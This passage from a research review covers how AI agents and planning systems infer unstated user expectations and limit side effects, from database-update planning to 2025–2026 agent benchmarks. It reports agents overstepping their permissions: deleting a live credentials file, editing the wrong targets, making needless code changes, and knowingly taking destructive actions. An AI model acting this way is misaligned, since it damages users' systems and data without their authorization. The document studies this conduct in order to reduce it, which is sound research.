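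For simplicity, the two models share the same states. The method also works if several of the robot's states correspond to one of the human's, as long as every state in the human's model has at least one counterpart in the robot's. A database and the user's view of it are related in the same way.

The expectation set contains the outcomes that the user expects the agent to bring about or avoid, whether or not the user stated them. Each expectation consists of a group of states, a comparison such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number. If x(s) is how often a policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less, then the expectation x(s) = 0 means that the agent must never enter s, and x(s) > 0 means that it must have some chance of reaching s. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that such numbers can represent what people want, not that people think in them.

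Two definitions connect expectations to rewards:

- A reward is acceptable to the user if every policy the user thinks the agent might choose would meet every expectation in the human's model. (The paper's term is "human-sufficient".)
- An acceptable reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the robot's model fails at least one expectation.

Because the two models differ, a user can reason perfectly and still give a misspecified reward. In the request about Brown, the user expected, but didn't say, that the other four lines of the list would stay the same.

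### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan's first theorem states that in some tasks, every reward the user would accept is misspecified. Their proof uses an agent that can press one of two switches. Either press ends the task, in a safe state or an unsafe one, and the user has the switches the wrong way round:

| Switch | Result in the human's model | Result in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
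| Left | Safe | Unsafe |
| Right | Unsafe | Safe |

The user expects the agent to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one. Since the agent acts only once, the reward function consists of two numbers, R(left) and R(right).

1. The user accepts a reward only if they expect it to make the agent press left. Pressing left must therefore be optimal in the human's model, so R(left) ≥ R(right).
2. The agent compares the same two numbers, so pressing left is also optimal in the robot's model.
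3. In the robot's model, pressing left leads to the unsafe state. The reward is therefore misspecified.

The agent can reach the safe state. But a reward that reliably made it do so would have to satisfy R(right) > R(left), and the user would reject that reward as dangerous.

The proof works only if the rewards are for pressing the switches. Suppose the user could instead give a reward of 1 for being in the safe state. The user would expect the agent to press the left switch, and the agent would press the right one, but the user would still get the result they wanted. Mechergui and Sreedharan define rewards on actions, and the agent takes no action once the task has ended, so the theorem holds under their definition. But we can learn less from the example about rewards for outcomes, which they use in their own experiments.

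They conclude that looking for the user's one "true" reward function can be a mistake. In the example, the user's reward is exactly right for the world the user has in mind, but the user's expectations also apply in the real world, because the user wants the safe state whichever switch leads there. The agent should therefore look for a policy that meets those expectations in its own model, or recognize that none exists.

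### Working back from the reward

The agent doesn't know the expectation set, so it has to infer the set from the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan show how to do this in a simple case where the user has goal states the agent must visit and forbidden states it must avoid, and expects the agent to follow an optimal policy. They also give the agent the human's model, whereas PIQUE had to build its user model from the conversation.

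Treating states with high rewards as goals and states with low rewards as forbidden would be simpler but unreliable. People often use rewards to guide an agent along a particular route, so a state with a high reward may only be a step on the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even slightly confusing such steps with goals leads to severe misalignment. People may also give no special reward to states that they think the agent is certain to reach, or certain never to reach.

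The agent instead solves the task in the human's model and examines all the optimal policies there. If any of them visits a state, that state can't be forbidden, because the user would have rejected a reward that might lead to it. If any of them misses a state, that state can't be a goal, for the same reason. This leaves two lists:

- States that no optimal policy visits may be forbidden.
- States that every optimal policy visits may be goals.

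The lists include every real goal and forbidden state, but they can also include many other states. If the best route through a building uses one corridor, all the other corridors go on the list of possibly forbidden states, even though the user probably wouldn't mind the agent using most of them.

The agent builds the lists with linear programs, which are optimization problems that standard software can solve efficiently. For each state, it looks for a policy that earns the maximum reward and visits that state. If none exists, the state may be forbidden. It then looks for a policy that earns the maximum reward and avoids the state. If none exists, the state may be a goal.

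Next, the agent uses its own model to look for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If it finds one, it can go ahead without asking, because the policy meets the user's expectations whichever of the listed states matter. Otherwise, another linear program finds the policy that breaks these conditions least, and the agent asks about the states where that policy breaks them, such as whether it needs to avoid a certain corridor. If the user says yes, the agent must respect that condition from then on; otherwise, it drops the condition. The agent repeats this until it finds a policy, learns that there isn't one, or has no more states to ask about.

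For the request about Brown, this procedure would give the same result as PIQUE. In the human's model, no optimal policy leads to a list on which Smith or Pullum has a new manager, so all such lists may be forbidden. Moving Brown to Marketing avoids them, so the agent would do that without asking. It would also overlook Brown's move to Los Angeles, because the method guards only against side effects that the human's model represents, and the states in that model don't include departments or cities.

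Users don't always work out the best policy, so Mechergui and Sreedharan also describe a version for users who might expect a merely good one. In this version, a state may be forbidden if at least one sufficiently likely policy avoids it, and it may be a goal if at least one such policy visits it. The lists of possible forbidden states and possible goals both get longer, and the same state can appear on both, so the agent would probably have to ask more questions.

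### Five grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid, in four sizes each, with five random layouts per size. The agent had to reach a goal square and avoid certain others. In each case the human's model contained a mistake about the grid. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest grids:

| Grid | What the user has wrong | Questions, smallest to largest grid | Violated expectations without questions, smallest to largest grid |
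|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway | 2.2 to 14.25 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 2.4 to 11.75 | 1.4 to 6 |
| Four Rooms | Which doors the agent can use | 1.4 to 4.4 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Puddle | Where the different terrain is | 3 to 2.4 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 1.7 to 7.5 | 1 to 1.4 |

The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25, with the highest average on a grid of 121 squares. Even on the largest grids, the method took less than five minutes. It is guaranteed not to violate an expectation if the human's model is correct and the user answers truthfully.

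The last column shows a modified form of inverse reward design, a 2017 method that treats the stated reward as evidence about a true one. The modified version skipped that inference. It gave a high reward to every possible goal and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden state, then maximized the total. It took less than a second but violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. It couldn't ask questions, so the comparison shows that asking helps, but not that Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent chooses its questions especially well.

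Another method, minimax-regret querying, could ask questions but solved no problems within 30 minutes, because it first had to calculate an exponentially growing number of policies. This is evidence about its speed but not about the quality of its questions.

No people took part in these tests. A program answered each question from the correct list of goals and forbidden states, and the agent had an exact copy of the user's mistaken beliefs. An agent working with real users would have neither advantage.

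### What users think is unavoidable

People also leave out things they want but expect to happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to a famous art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city center. The agent plans a metro journey, which reaches the museum but misses the sights along the walk. The tourist didn't ask to see them because every route the tourist could imagine went past them.

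Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every route from the start to the goal passes through it. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the human's model that the user wants the agent to visit. The river crossing is a bottleneck for the tourist but not for an agent that knows about the metro. The bottleneck test is stricter than Mechergui and Sreedharan's test for possible goals, which considers only optimal policies.

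The agent can find possible subgoals without knowing exactly what the user believes. It starts with a set of models that the user might have, finds the bottlenecks in each, and treats every bottleneck as a possible subgoal. The set of models could be infinite, since the user might assign any probability to each result of an action. But whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which results are possible, not on how likely they are. The agent can therefore replace each action that has an uncertain result with several deterministic actions, one for each possible result. If there are finitely many states and actions, this leaves finitely many models to check.

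To check whether a state is a bottleneck, the agent assigns a large penalty to that state and a small reward to the goal. If some policy still earns a positive total reward, the agent must be able to reach the goal without entering that state.

The agent then works out which possible subgoals it could visit on a single trip. If it can visit all of them, it does so without asking. If not, it plans its questions as another Markov decision process, in which each action is a question and each state records the answers so far. Every question carries a penalty, and the agent treats yes and no as equally likely. It stops asking when it can visit all the remaining possible subgoals, or when it learns that the user wants a combination it can't achieve.

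Suppose the possible subgoals are a bridge, a square and a closed street. The agent can visit the bridge and the square on one route, but it can't enter the street. If it asks about the street first, one question is enough, because either the street is a subgoal and no route will work, or it isn't and the agent can visit both of the other places. If it asks about the bridge first, it still has to ask about the street, whatever the answer. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about the unreachable places first is always optimal.

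Minimizing questions can make the result worse in other ways. If the agent can take the tourist over the bridge and through the square, it will do so even if the metro is much faster and the tourist doesn't care about the bridge or the square. The agent never asks an extra question just to find a shorter route. Tulli and colleagues suggest testing whether people would accept more questions in return for greater efficiency.

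They tested the method on four kinds of grid and compared it with asking about every bottleneck:

| Grid size | Questions with planning | Questions about everything | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2.0–3.3 | 3.7–4.8 | 22–41% |
| 6×6 | 3.2–4.3 | 3.7–7.7 | 13–40% |
| 8×8, except Four Rooms | 3.2 | 11.6 | About 72% |

In the 8×8 version of Four Rooms, asking about everything took only 3.2 questions, so there were few questions to save. Each setting had only three runs, and none of the three p-values for the 6×6 grids is significant at the 5% level. The 8×8 result is more impressive, but narrowing down the possible subgoals on those grids took more than five minutes. The method also covers only places the user wants the agent to visit, with no equivalent of the forbidden states that protect Smith and Pullum.

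Tulli and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with users, but other research supports its assumption that people's instructions depend on their beliefs about the agent and its surroundings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgments of its behavior. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected the preferences they expressed. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) show that standard learning methods can mistake a person's misunderstanding of how the world works for a preference.

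### Earlier penalties without a user model

An older approach tries to prevent side effects without estimating what the user believes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed side effects as a problem for machine learning, and researchers then developed penalties for disrupting the world. These penalties apply equally to side effects inside and outside the user's view.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

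reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. It should be high enough that the agent walks around a vase, but low enough that the agent still breaks eggs to make an omelette.

The choice of baseline matters because the agent may find undesirable ways to reduce the penalty:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent stops changes made by others, for example by taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
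| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work, for example by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, collecting the reward and putting it back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent can miss delayed effects, unless it also predicts what would happen next |

Krakovna and colleagues recommend the last baseline, with predictions added. They measure distance by relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from x to y, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent is in state s and the baseline is b, the distance is

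the average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

In one test, an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner removes more future possibilities than pushing it to the side, so it gets a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave both pushes the maximum penalty and failed the test.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that the agent doesn't try to maximize. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total the agent could earn for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

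Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

One method penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. It adds up the changes, scales the sum and subtracts it from the agent's reward. The goals can be random, because an action such as breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer had in mind. In one test, five random goals were enough. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from disabling its off switch. The full method produced the best outcome in all five small grid worlds tested, while the researchers' version of relative reachability did so in three.

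In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) based the penalty on a single auxiliary goal and tested it in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and change. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which its reward ignored. Across four tasks, the agent with the penalty caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects caused by an otherwise similar agent without it. It earned more reward than the other agent in two tasks, about the same in one and less in the fourth.

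These penalties treat a harmful change the same as a harmless one of the same size. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that runs a chemical plant under a penalty for the total mass of waste. The agent might choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. With a stronger penalty it could shut down the plant, and with a weaker one it could still make the toxic waste. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some tasks, such as driving on a highway.

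In the request about Brown, the system can reverse either candidate action later. A version of relative reachability that penalizes only irreversible changes would therefore give both actions a penalty of zero and couldn't choose between them. PIQUE can choose because its user model takes account of the list that the user has seen.

A penalty of this kind can help where the user's view gives no warning. In Qu and colleagues' example, coding agents deleted the only copy of a live system's credentials, which removed future possibilities that the user might have cared about but not thought to mention. But deleting the only copy of a junk file also removes future possibilities, so the agent needs some information about which possibilities matter to treat the two files differently. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

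Later work adds more of this information. Lindner and colleagues had already suggested that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback. Mechergui and Sreedharan, and Tulli and colleagues, base the agent's questions on what the user may believe. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models. They also adjust the penalty's strength as the agent works. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents that do office work, counts changes the user didn't authorize, regardless of size.

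## Do current AI agents keep side effects down when instructions are vague?

The planning methods described so far mostly ran in small simulated worlds with a known set of states. Today's AI agents edit files, send email and run commands on live services, and people usually instruct them in a sentence or two of ordinary English. Since 2025, several research groups have measured what these agents change beyond what the user asked for. They have found that agents often finish the task but also cause side effects, especially when the instruction doesn't make clear which object to act on. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls a finished task with harmful side effects a "harmful success" and points out that finishing the task may reassure the user and hide the damage.

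In most of these tests, the researchers decide in advance which changes the user has authorized and count any other change as a side effect, whether it is inside or outside the user's view.

### When the instruction doesn't identify the target

Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on the work of building, releasing and running software. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of a codebase, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. For each one they wrote a fully explicit instruction by hand, then produced 31 other versions by swapping phrases in and out, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The versions differ in three ways:

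| What varies | Levels | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent clarity | 4 | The instruction states the action in full | It leaves out context and hints at a live system |
| Target certainty | 4 | It names a single object | It uses a phrase like "the old one", which fits several |
| Blast radius, or how far a mistake could spread | 2 | The action affects a contained, low-impact area | It affects something shared or live, and can't be undone |

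The system and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions of a task, so differences in behavior should come from the wording. The tests used five combinations of an agent (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode) and a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4). The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without approval. A program compared the system's state before and after each run.

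An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object, made a broader or more destructive change than necessary, or both. Depending on the combination, this happened in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted. (The paper's abstract applies the higher range to all runs, but the detailed results show that it covers only runs with an action.)

The next table compares the two ends of each scale. Its last three columns are percentages of the runs in which the agent acted, and a run can count as both "wrong target" and "too broad":

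| What varies | Agent acted | Correct action only | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, clearest to vaguest | 72.3 → 58.5 | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
| Target, clearest to vaguest | 70.9 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
| Blast radius, small to large | 65.5 → 64.0 | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

Unclear targets caused by far the most damage. When a phrase fits several objects equally well, even a careful agent can't know which one the user meant. The 8.6% therefore shows that agents go ahead when they should ask, not that they are bad at choosing among candidates.

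The agents also acted about as often when the instruction mentioned a shared or live system as when it didn't. This may be because only the wording changed, so an agent that looked around would have found the same files and services either way. The blast-radius scale also has only two levels, which makes an effect harder to detect. Still, a person who read that a mistake would reach customers would probably check before deleting anything.

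The rate of overly broad changes also depended on the kind of task. It was 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing or labeling reports of software problems, where the correct action changes one object. It rose to 59.8% on tasks that control deployments and traffic, and 77.2% on tasks involving infrastructure and monitoring. In the last two groups, agents work through shared settings, such as routing rules and quotas, that affect much more than the object in the request. The 77.2% is rough because it comes from very few tasks (the paper lists seven in one place and mentions three in another).

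PIQUE could identify from the schema which edits might affect other people, but a coding agent often has no comparable record of what depends on a shared setting.

### Unclear requests in an office

*Task Success Is Not Enough* found a similar pattern in email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two messages with that subject. All 11 models had instructions to ask a short question when a request was ambiguous, but they changed something without asking in 38.8% of runs on the 45 ambiguous tasks. They made unauthorized changes in 8.4% of runs on the other 156 tasks.

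The models acted without asking in 76.1% of runs when the ambiguous object belonged to an email thread, a recurring series of meetings or a group of linked tickets, compared with 10.6% when it stood alone. These figures are imprecise because they come from 8 and 12 tasks respectively, but they fit the finding about shared settings.

Models that completed similar numbers of tasks could differ greatly in how often they caused side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. The average across all 11 models was 15.2%.

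Some of those changes might have pleased the user. In another task, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock, and the guests include people from outside the company. The test counts notifying them of the new time as a side effect. But Salveter and Maier's scheduling program automatically sent James Parker a message about his appointment, and many users would expect the same here. The paper describes its boundaries as an explicit default that others can inspect, and doesn't claim that they are right for every user.

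### When nobody states the limits

In Qu and colleagues' clean-up example, it is fairly clear what the user wants removed, but not how far the agent may go. The folder holds two junk files, two project files and .env.old, which looks like junk but is the only copy of a live system's credentials. A cautious agent would delete the two junk files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. It still passed the automatic check for task completion, because the junk was gone.

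OverEager-Bench, a benchmark by Qu and colleagues, has 500 scenarios like this one. Each contains traps, which are actions the user hasn't authorized, such as deleting .env.old. A scenario qualifies only if an agent could finish the task without triggering any trap, and if a scripted cautious agent triggers fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. So there is always a candidate action with none of the listed side effects, as there was for Brown.

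While designing the benchmark, they noticed that telling an agent what it may touch changes what the test measures. The agent no longer has to work out the limits for itself. To measure the effect, they ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating what the user permitted. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent triggered at least one trap:

| Model | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
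|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% probably overstates the usual effect. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. When they repeated the MiniMax runs without the paragraph, the rate fell from 21.1% to 6.6%. In the full set of 500, where the scenarios also differed in four other respects, GLM-4.6 did only 2.6 percentage points worse without stated limits than with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Stating the limits probably helps, but by how much in ordinary work is uncertain.

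The framework around the model had a larger and steadier effect. A framework is the program that gives a model its tools and decides when it must stop for approval. Three of the four in the test let the agent carry on by default, while OpenHands asks before continuing. Here are the results for the three models that ran in all four, on the full set of scenarios:

| Framework | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
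|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands had the lowest rate with every model, and it also completed the most tasks, so it didn't avoid side effects simply by doing less. But the frameworks differ in more than their approval rules, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of asking. OpenHands did less well on clean-up tasks like the folder example. In a repeat of the experiment, it triggered traps in 20% of its runs on 25 such scenarios, compared with 8% for Claude Code.

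The rates may also be somewhat too high. Qu and colleagues used fixed rules to detect violations and had two people check 50 runs. The rules flagged 25 of these runs as violations, but the reviewers' combined judgment confirmed only 19. All six false alarms came from one category of scenario. The rules caught every violation the reviewers found, but the reviewers could see the rules' results before judging, which weakens this evidence.

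### When the agent should have stopped

Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard make similar mistakes. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, describe "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They tested nine models on 90 tasks, 30 of which were ambiguous or left out details. In one of those 30, the user says that a script in the current folder will organize the files and asks the agent to run it. The folder contains two scripts, and one deletes everything. Agents often chose a script by its name without reading either one.

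On the ambiguous tasks, the models showed blind goal-directedness in 74.0% of cases and fully carried out the undesirable action in 42.6%. Across all 90 tasks, the figures were 80.8% and 41.3%. Completion rates were lower partly because the models lacked the skill to finish the action. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, showed blind goal-directedness on 76.6% of the ambiguous tasks but completed the undesirable action on only 16.6%, so a test that checked only the computer's final state would have made it look safe.

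Telling the models to pause and reflect before each step reduced blind goal-directedness. The overall rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. But models didn't always avoid the problems they identified. On a task about protecting confidential files, o4-mini wrote that the requested permission setting was insecure and that a stricter one would be safer, then applied the insecure one anyway.

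These rates don't measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably brought out the behavior. A language model judged the results. Its judgments matched people's well on a sample of 48 runs, but all 48 came from GPT-4.1. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Coding agents often change code when no change is needed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real reports of bugs that had already been fixed in the code. Their benchmark, FixedBench, allowed edits to comments, documentation and tests but counted any other code change as a failure. Five recent models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed in this way in 35–65% of cases.

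The principle behind PIQUE implies that an agent should change nothing if the system already satisfies the request, since that is the least disruptive way to satisfy it. The agents could have discovered that the fix was already in place, because it was the most recent entry in the project's history.

What the instruction said about doing nothing had a large effect. The table shows how often two of the models made needless edits:

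| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it has gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Just telling the agents to check first didn't help, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Sonnet 4.6 recognized in about 80% of runs that the bug was gone under each of the last two instructions, but only the last one told it that leaving the code alone was an acceptable result. More reasoning made no significant difference either, at least for GPT-5.4 mini.

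The instruction that worked best also led agents to leave more bugs unfixed when an earlier fix had failed. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 other cases in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug. With the bug report alone, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With permission to change nothing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. An agent that makes fewer changes will cause fewer side effects, but it may also leave the user's problem unsolved. The instruction did not reduce the agents' success on bugs that nobody had tried to fix.

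### Developers' own tests

None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, or anything newer. For recent models, the main evidence comes from the companies that make them, which usually publish less detail about their methods.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce one kind of side effect through training. OpenAI had observed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working. It therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OwnYourAI, a website that reproduces the results, lists scores of 0.88 for the new model and 0.76 for its predecessor on a test of avoiding destructive actions. Reverting a user's edits is a side effect on something the user knows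 about, and PIQUE's ranking would also have counted against it.

A later model showed that progress can reverse. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about files that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted, quotes OpenAI's June 2026 warning that the model tended to assume that "actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". PIQUE works from nearly the opposite assumption. In OpenAI's internal simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive behavior was 0.019%, about six times that of GPT-5.5. Both rates are far below those in the public benchmarks, probably because the benchmarks consist of tasks that invite mistakes.

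OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are much better. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, while Astra never did. This doesn't show that Astra stays within its limits in every setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. Six days after release, OpenAI also added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

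The 0% is also for hard or impossible tasks, which aren't necessarily vague. An agent may respect a boundary someone has set and still guess badly when nobody has set one, so the score doesn't show how Astra would treat the file .env.old.

Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. If so, better information about side effects wouldn't be enough to prevent these actions. The model would also have to give that information more weight when choosing what to do.

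### Ranking, and what the user believes

These experiments measure how often side effects happen, but none compares an agent that ranks its options by side effects with one that doesn't. They also don't systematically record which alternatives an agent considered. A low rate of side effects could come from an agent ranking its options well, from it asking questions, from a framework that blocks risky commands, or from a model too weak to complete the actions it attempts.

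OverEager-Bench would suit an experiment on ranking interpretations by their side effects, because every scenario has a way to finish without triggering a trap. Ranking would often be useless in the vaguest versions of UnderSpecBench. For example, if "the old one" fits three branches, deleting any of them removes one branch, so comparing side effects can't identify the right one.

Casual requests cause another problem for a rule that minimizes changes. Unlike the request about Brown, a request to tidy a folder has no definite result. An agent that minimized changes could delete one junk file and stop, or treat the folder as tidy enough already. It would need some idea of what the user would accept as tidy before it could compare side effects.

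No test varies what the user believes about the system while keeping the system and the request the same. FixedBench comes closest. It gives agents the same bug report whether the code is broken, partly repaired or fully repaired, so the report can be out of date. But an agent can tell whether it is by examining the code, without considering the user. The company's database, in contrast, doesn't show whether the person asking about Brown has heard of the departments.

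Some instructions in UnderSpecBench may imply mistaken beliefs, but the benchmark doesn't measure them. Someone who asks an agent to delete "the stale config" seems to assume there is only one, much as Kaplan's questioners assumed that Sandy had taken the prelims. If there are three, the user may be wrong about the system or may just be writing carelessly. Ji and colleagues produced the vague wording by substitution, so it doesn't reflect a real user's belief, and the scoring doesn't distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless wording.

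Researchers could turn the request about Brown into a direct test by giving an agent the same database and request after two conversations, one where the user had listed only employees and managers and one where the user had also listed departments. Brown's transfer would be a visible side effect only for the second user. If the agent treated the two requests identically, its choice would not depend on the user's view.

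## What happens when the system's model of the user is wrong?

An agent whose choice depends on the user's view can still choose badly, because it has only an estimate of that view. A bad choice can also have other causes. The user may be wrong about the system, or the system may be wrong about its own structure. In Brown's company, the three errors might look like this:

| Who is wrong, and about what | Example | Result |
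|---|---|---|
| The user, about the system | The user thinks the company records a separate manager for each person | PIQUE allows for this and moves Brown to Marketing |
| The system, about the user | The user knows which city everyone works in but has asked only about managers | PIQUE moves Brown without counting his new city as a side effect |
| The system, about itself | The schema leaves out a program that unlocks office doors by department | Brown's transfer locks him out of the Sales office, which PIQUE couldn't have predicted |

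A better user model would help PIQUE take Brown's city into account, but it wouldn't help with the doors, because PIQUE predicts side effects from the schema, however accurate its user model is.

### Adams gets a new manager

Davidson and Kaplan's sample data contain a case where the right choice depends on something the user may never mention. They don't discuss it, but their data and ranking rules are enough to work it out. Adams is the only employee in Inventory, which Fisher runs in San Diego. Baker runs Marketing in Los Angeles. The user lists the employees and their managers, then asks the system to change Adams's manager from Fisher to Baker. As with Brown, there are two candidate actions:

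| | Before | Baker takes over Inventory | Adams moves to Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams's manager | Fisher | Baker | Baker |
| Other employees' managers | – | No change | No change |
| Adams's location | San Diego | San Diego | Los Angeles |
| Other employees' locations | – | No change | No change |

If the user's view contains only employees and managers, both candidates produce the same list and neither has an actual side effect on the view, so PIQUE compares their potential side effects instead. Making Baker the manager of Inventory could have changed other people's managers, because a department can have many employees. PIQUE therefore transfers Adams to Marketing, which could not have changed anyone else's manager.

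But the user may also know where people work and expect Adams to stay in San Diego. The transfer then has a side effect inside the user's view, while giving Inventory to Baker has none, so PIQUE has rejected the only action that does exactly what the user asked.

PIQUE would probably not alert the user to the mistake. The new list shows Baker beside Adams, as requested. PIQUE has to warn users about side effects on their view, but according to its user model there aren't any. Davidson and Kaplan designed the program to "fail 'softly'" by offering options or asking for clarification when it lacks information, but it does neither here because one interpretation clearly ranks first.

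Adding locations to the user model wouldn't be enough, because the graph rule ignores changes elsewhere in the same line of the list and would still approve the transfer. If PIQUE also checked the other columns, both candidates would have potential side effects, one on other people's managers and the other on Adams's location. PIQUE would then ask the user to choose, and its question would show that one option sends Adams to Los Angeles.

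Kaplan and Davidson's 1981 program could do better here, because it checked everything the user had looked at, not just the current view. If the user had listed locations before listing managers, the program would count the new location against the transfer and put Baker in charge of Inventory.

Neither program could help a user who knows from a visit that Adams works in San Diego. The 1981 program would find no side effects in the user's view for either candidate. If it then offered a choice, it would describe both options identically, because it describes options by their effects on that view.

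### Is it safe to underestimate the user?

Davidson and Kaplan argue that their conservative user model can make PIQUE pedantic but not mysterious. This is reasonable for explanations, since people lose little when a program avoids a term they already know. But PIQUE also uses the model to look for side effects, where underestimating what the user knows can do harm.

Write V for the view that the system attributes to the user and W for the view the user really has, and suppose that V is only part of W. Write S_V(a) for the side effects of action a that appear in V, and S_W(a) for those that appear in W. Anything that changes in V also changes in W, so

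S_V(a) ⊆ S_W(a).

Underestimating the user can therefore hide side effects but can't add any. Adams's transfer, for example, looks harmless only in the smaller view.

If the system overestimates how much the user notices, it may count changes that the user would never see, and so ask an unnecessary question or reject a good candidate. But if it finds an action with no side effects, the user won't see any unrequested changes, because the system has checked everything the user can see and more.

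A program could therefore keep two estimates of the user's view, a small one for explanations and a larger one for checking side effects. Davidson and Kaplan don't consider this approach, which has limits. If the larger estimate included departments, both Brown's transfer and making Baker the manager of Sales would have side effects, so PIQUE would no longer have a harmless candidate for the request it was designed to handle. An estimate that covered the whole database would cause the same problem with most requests.

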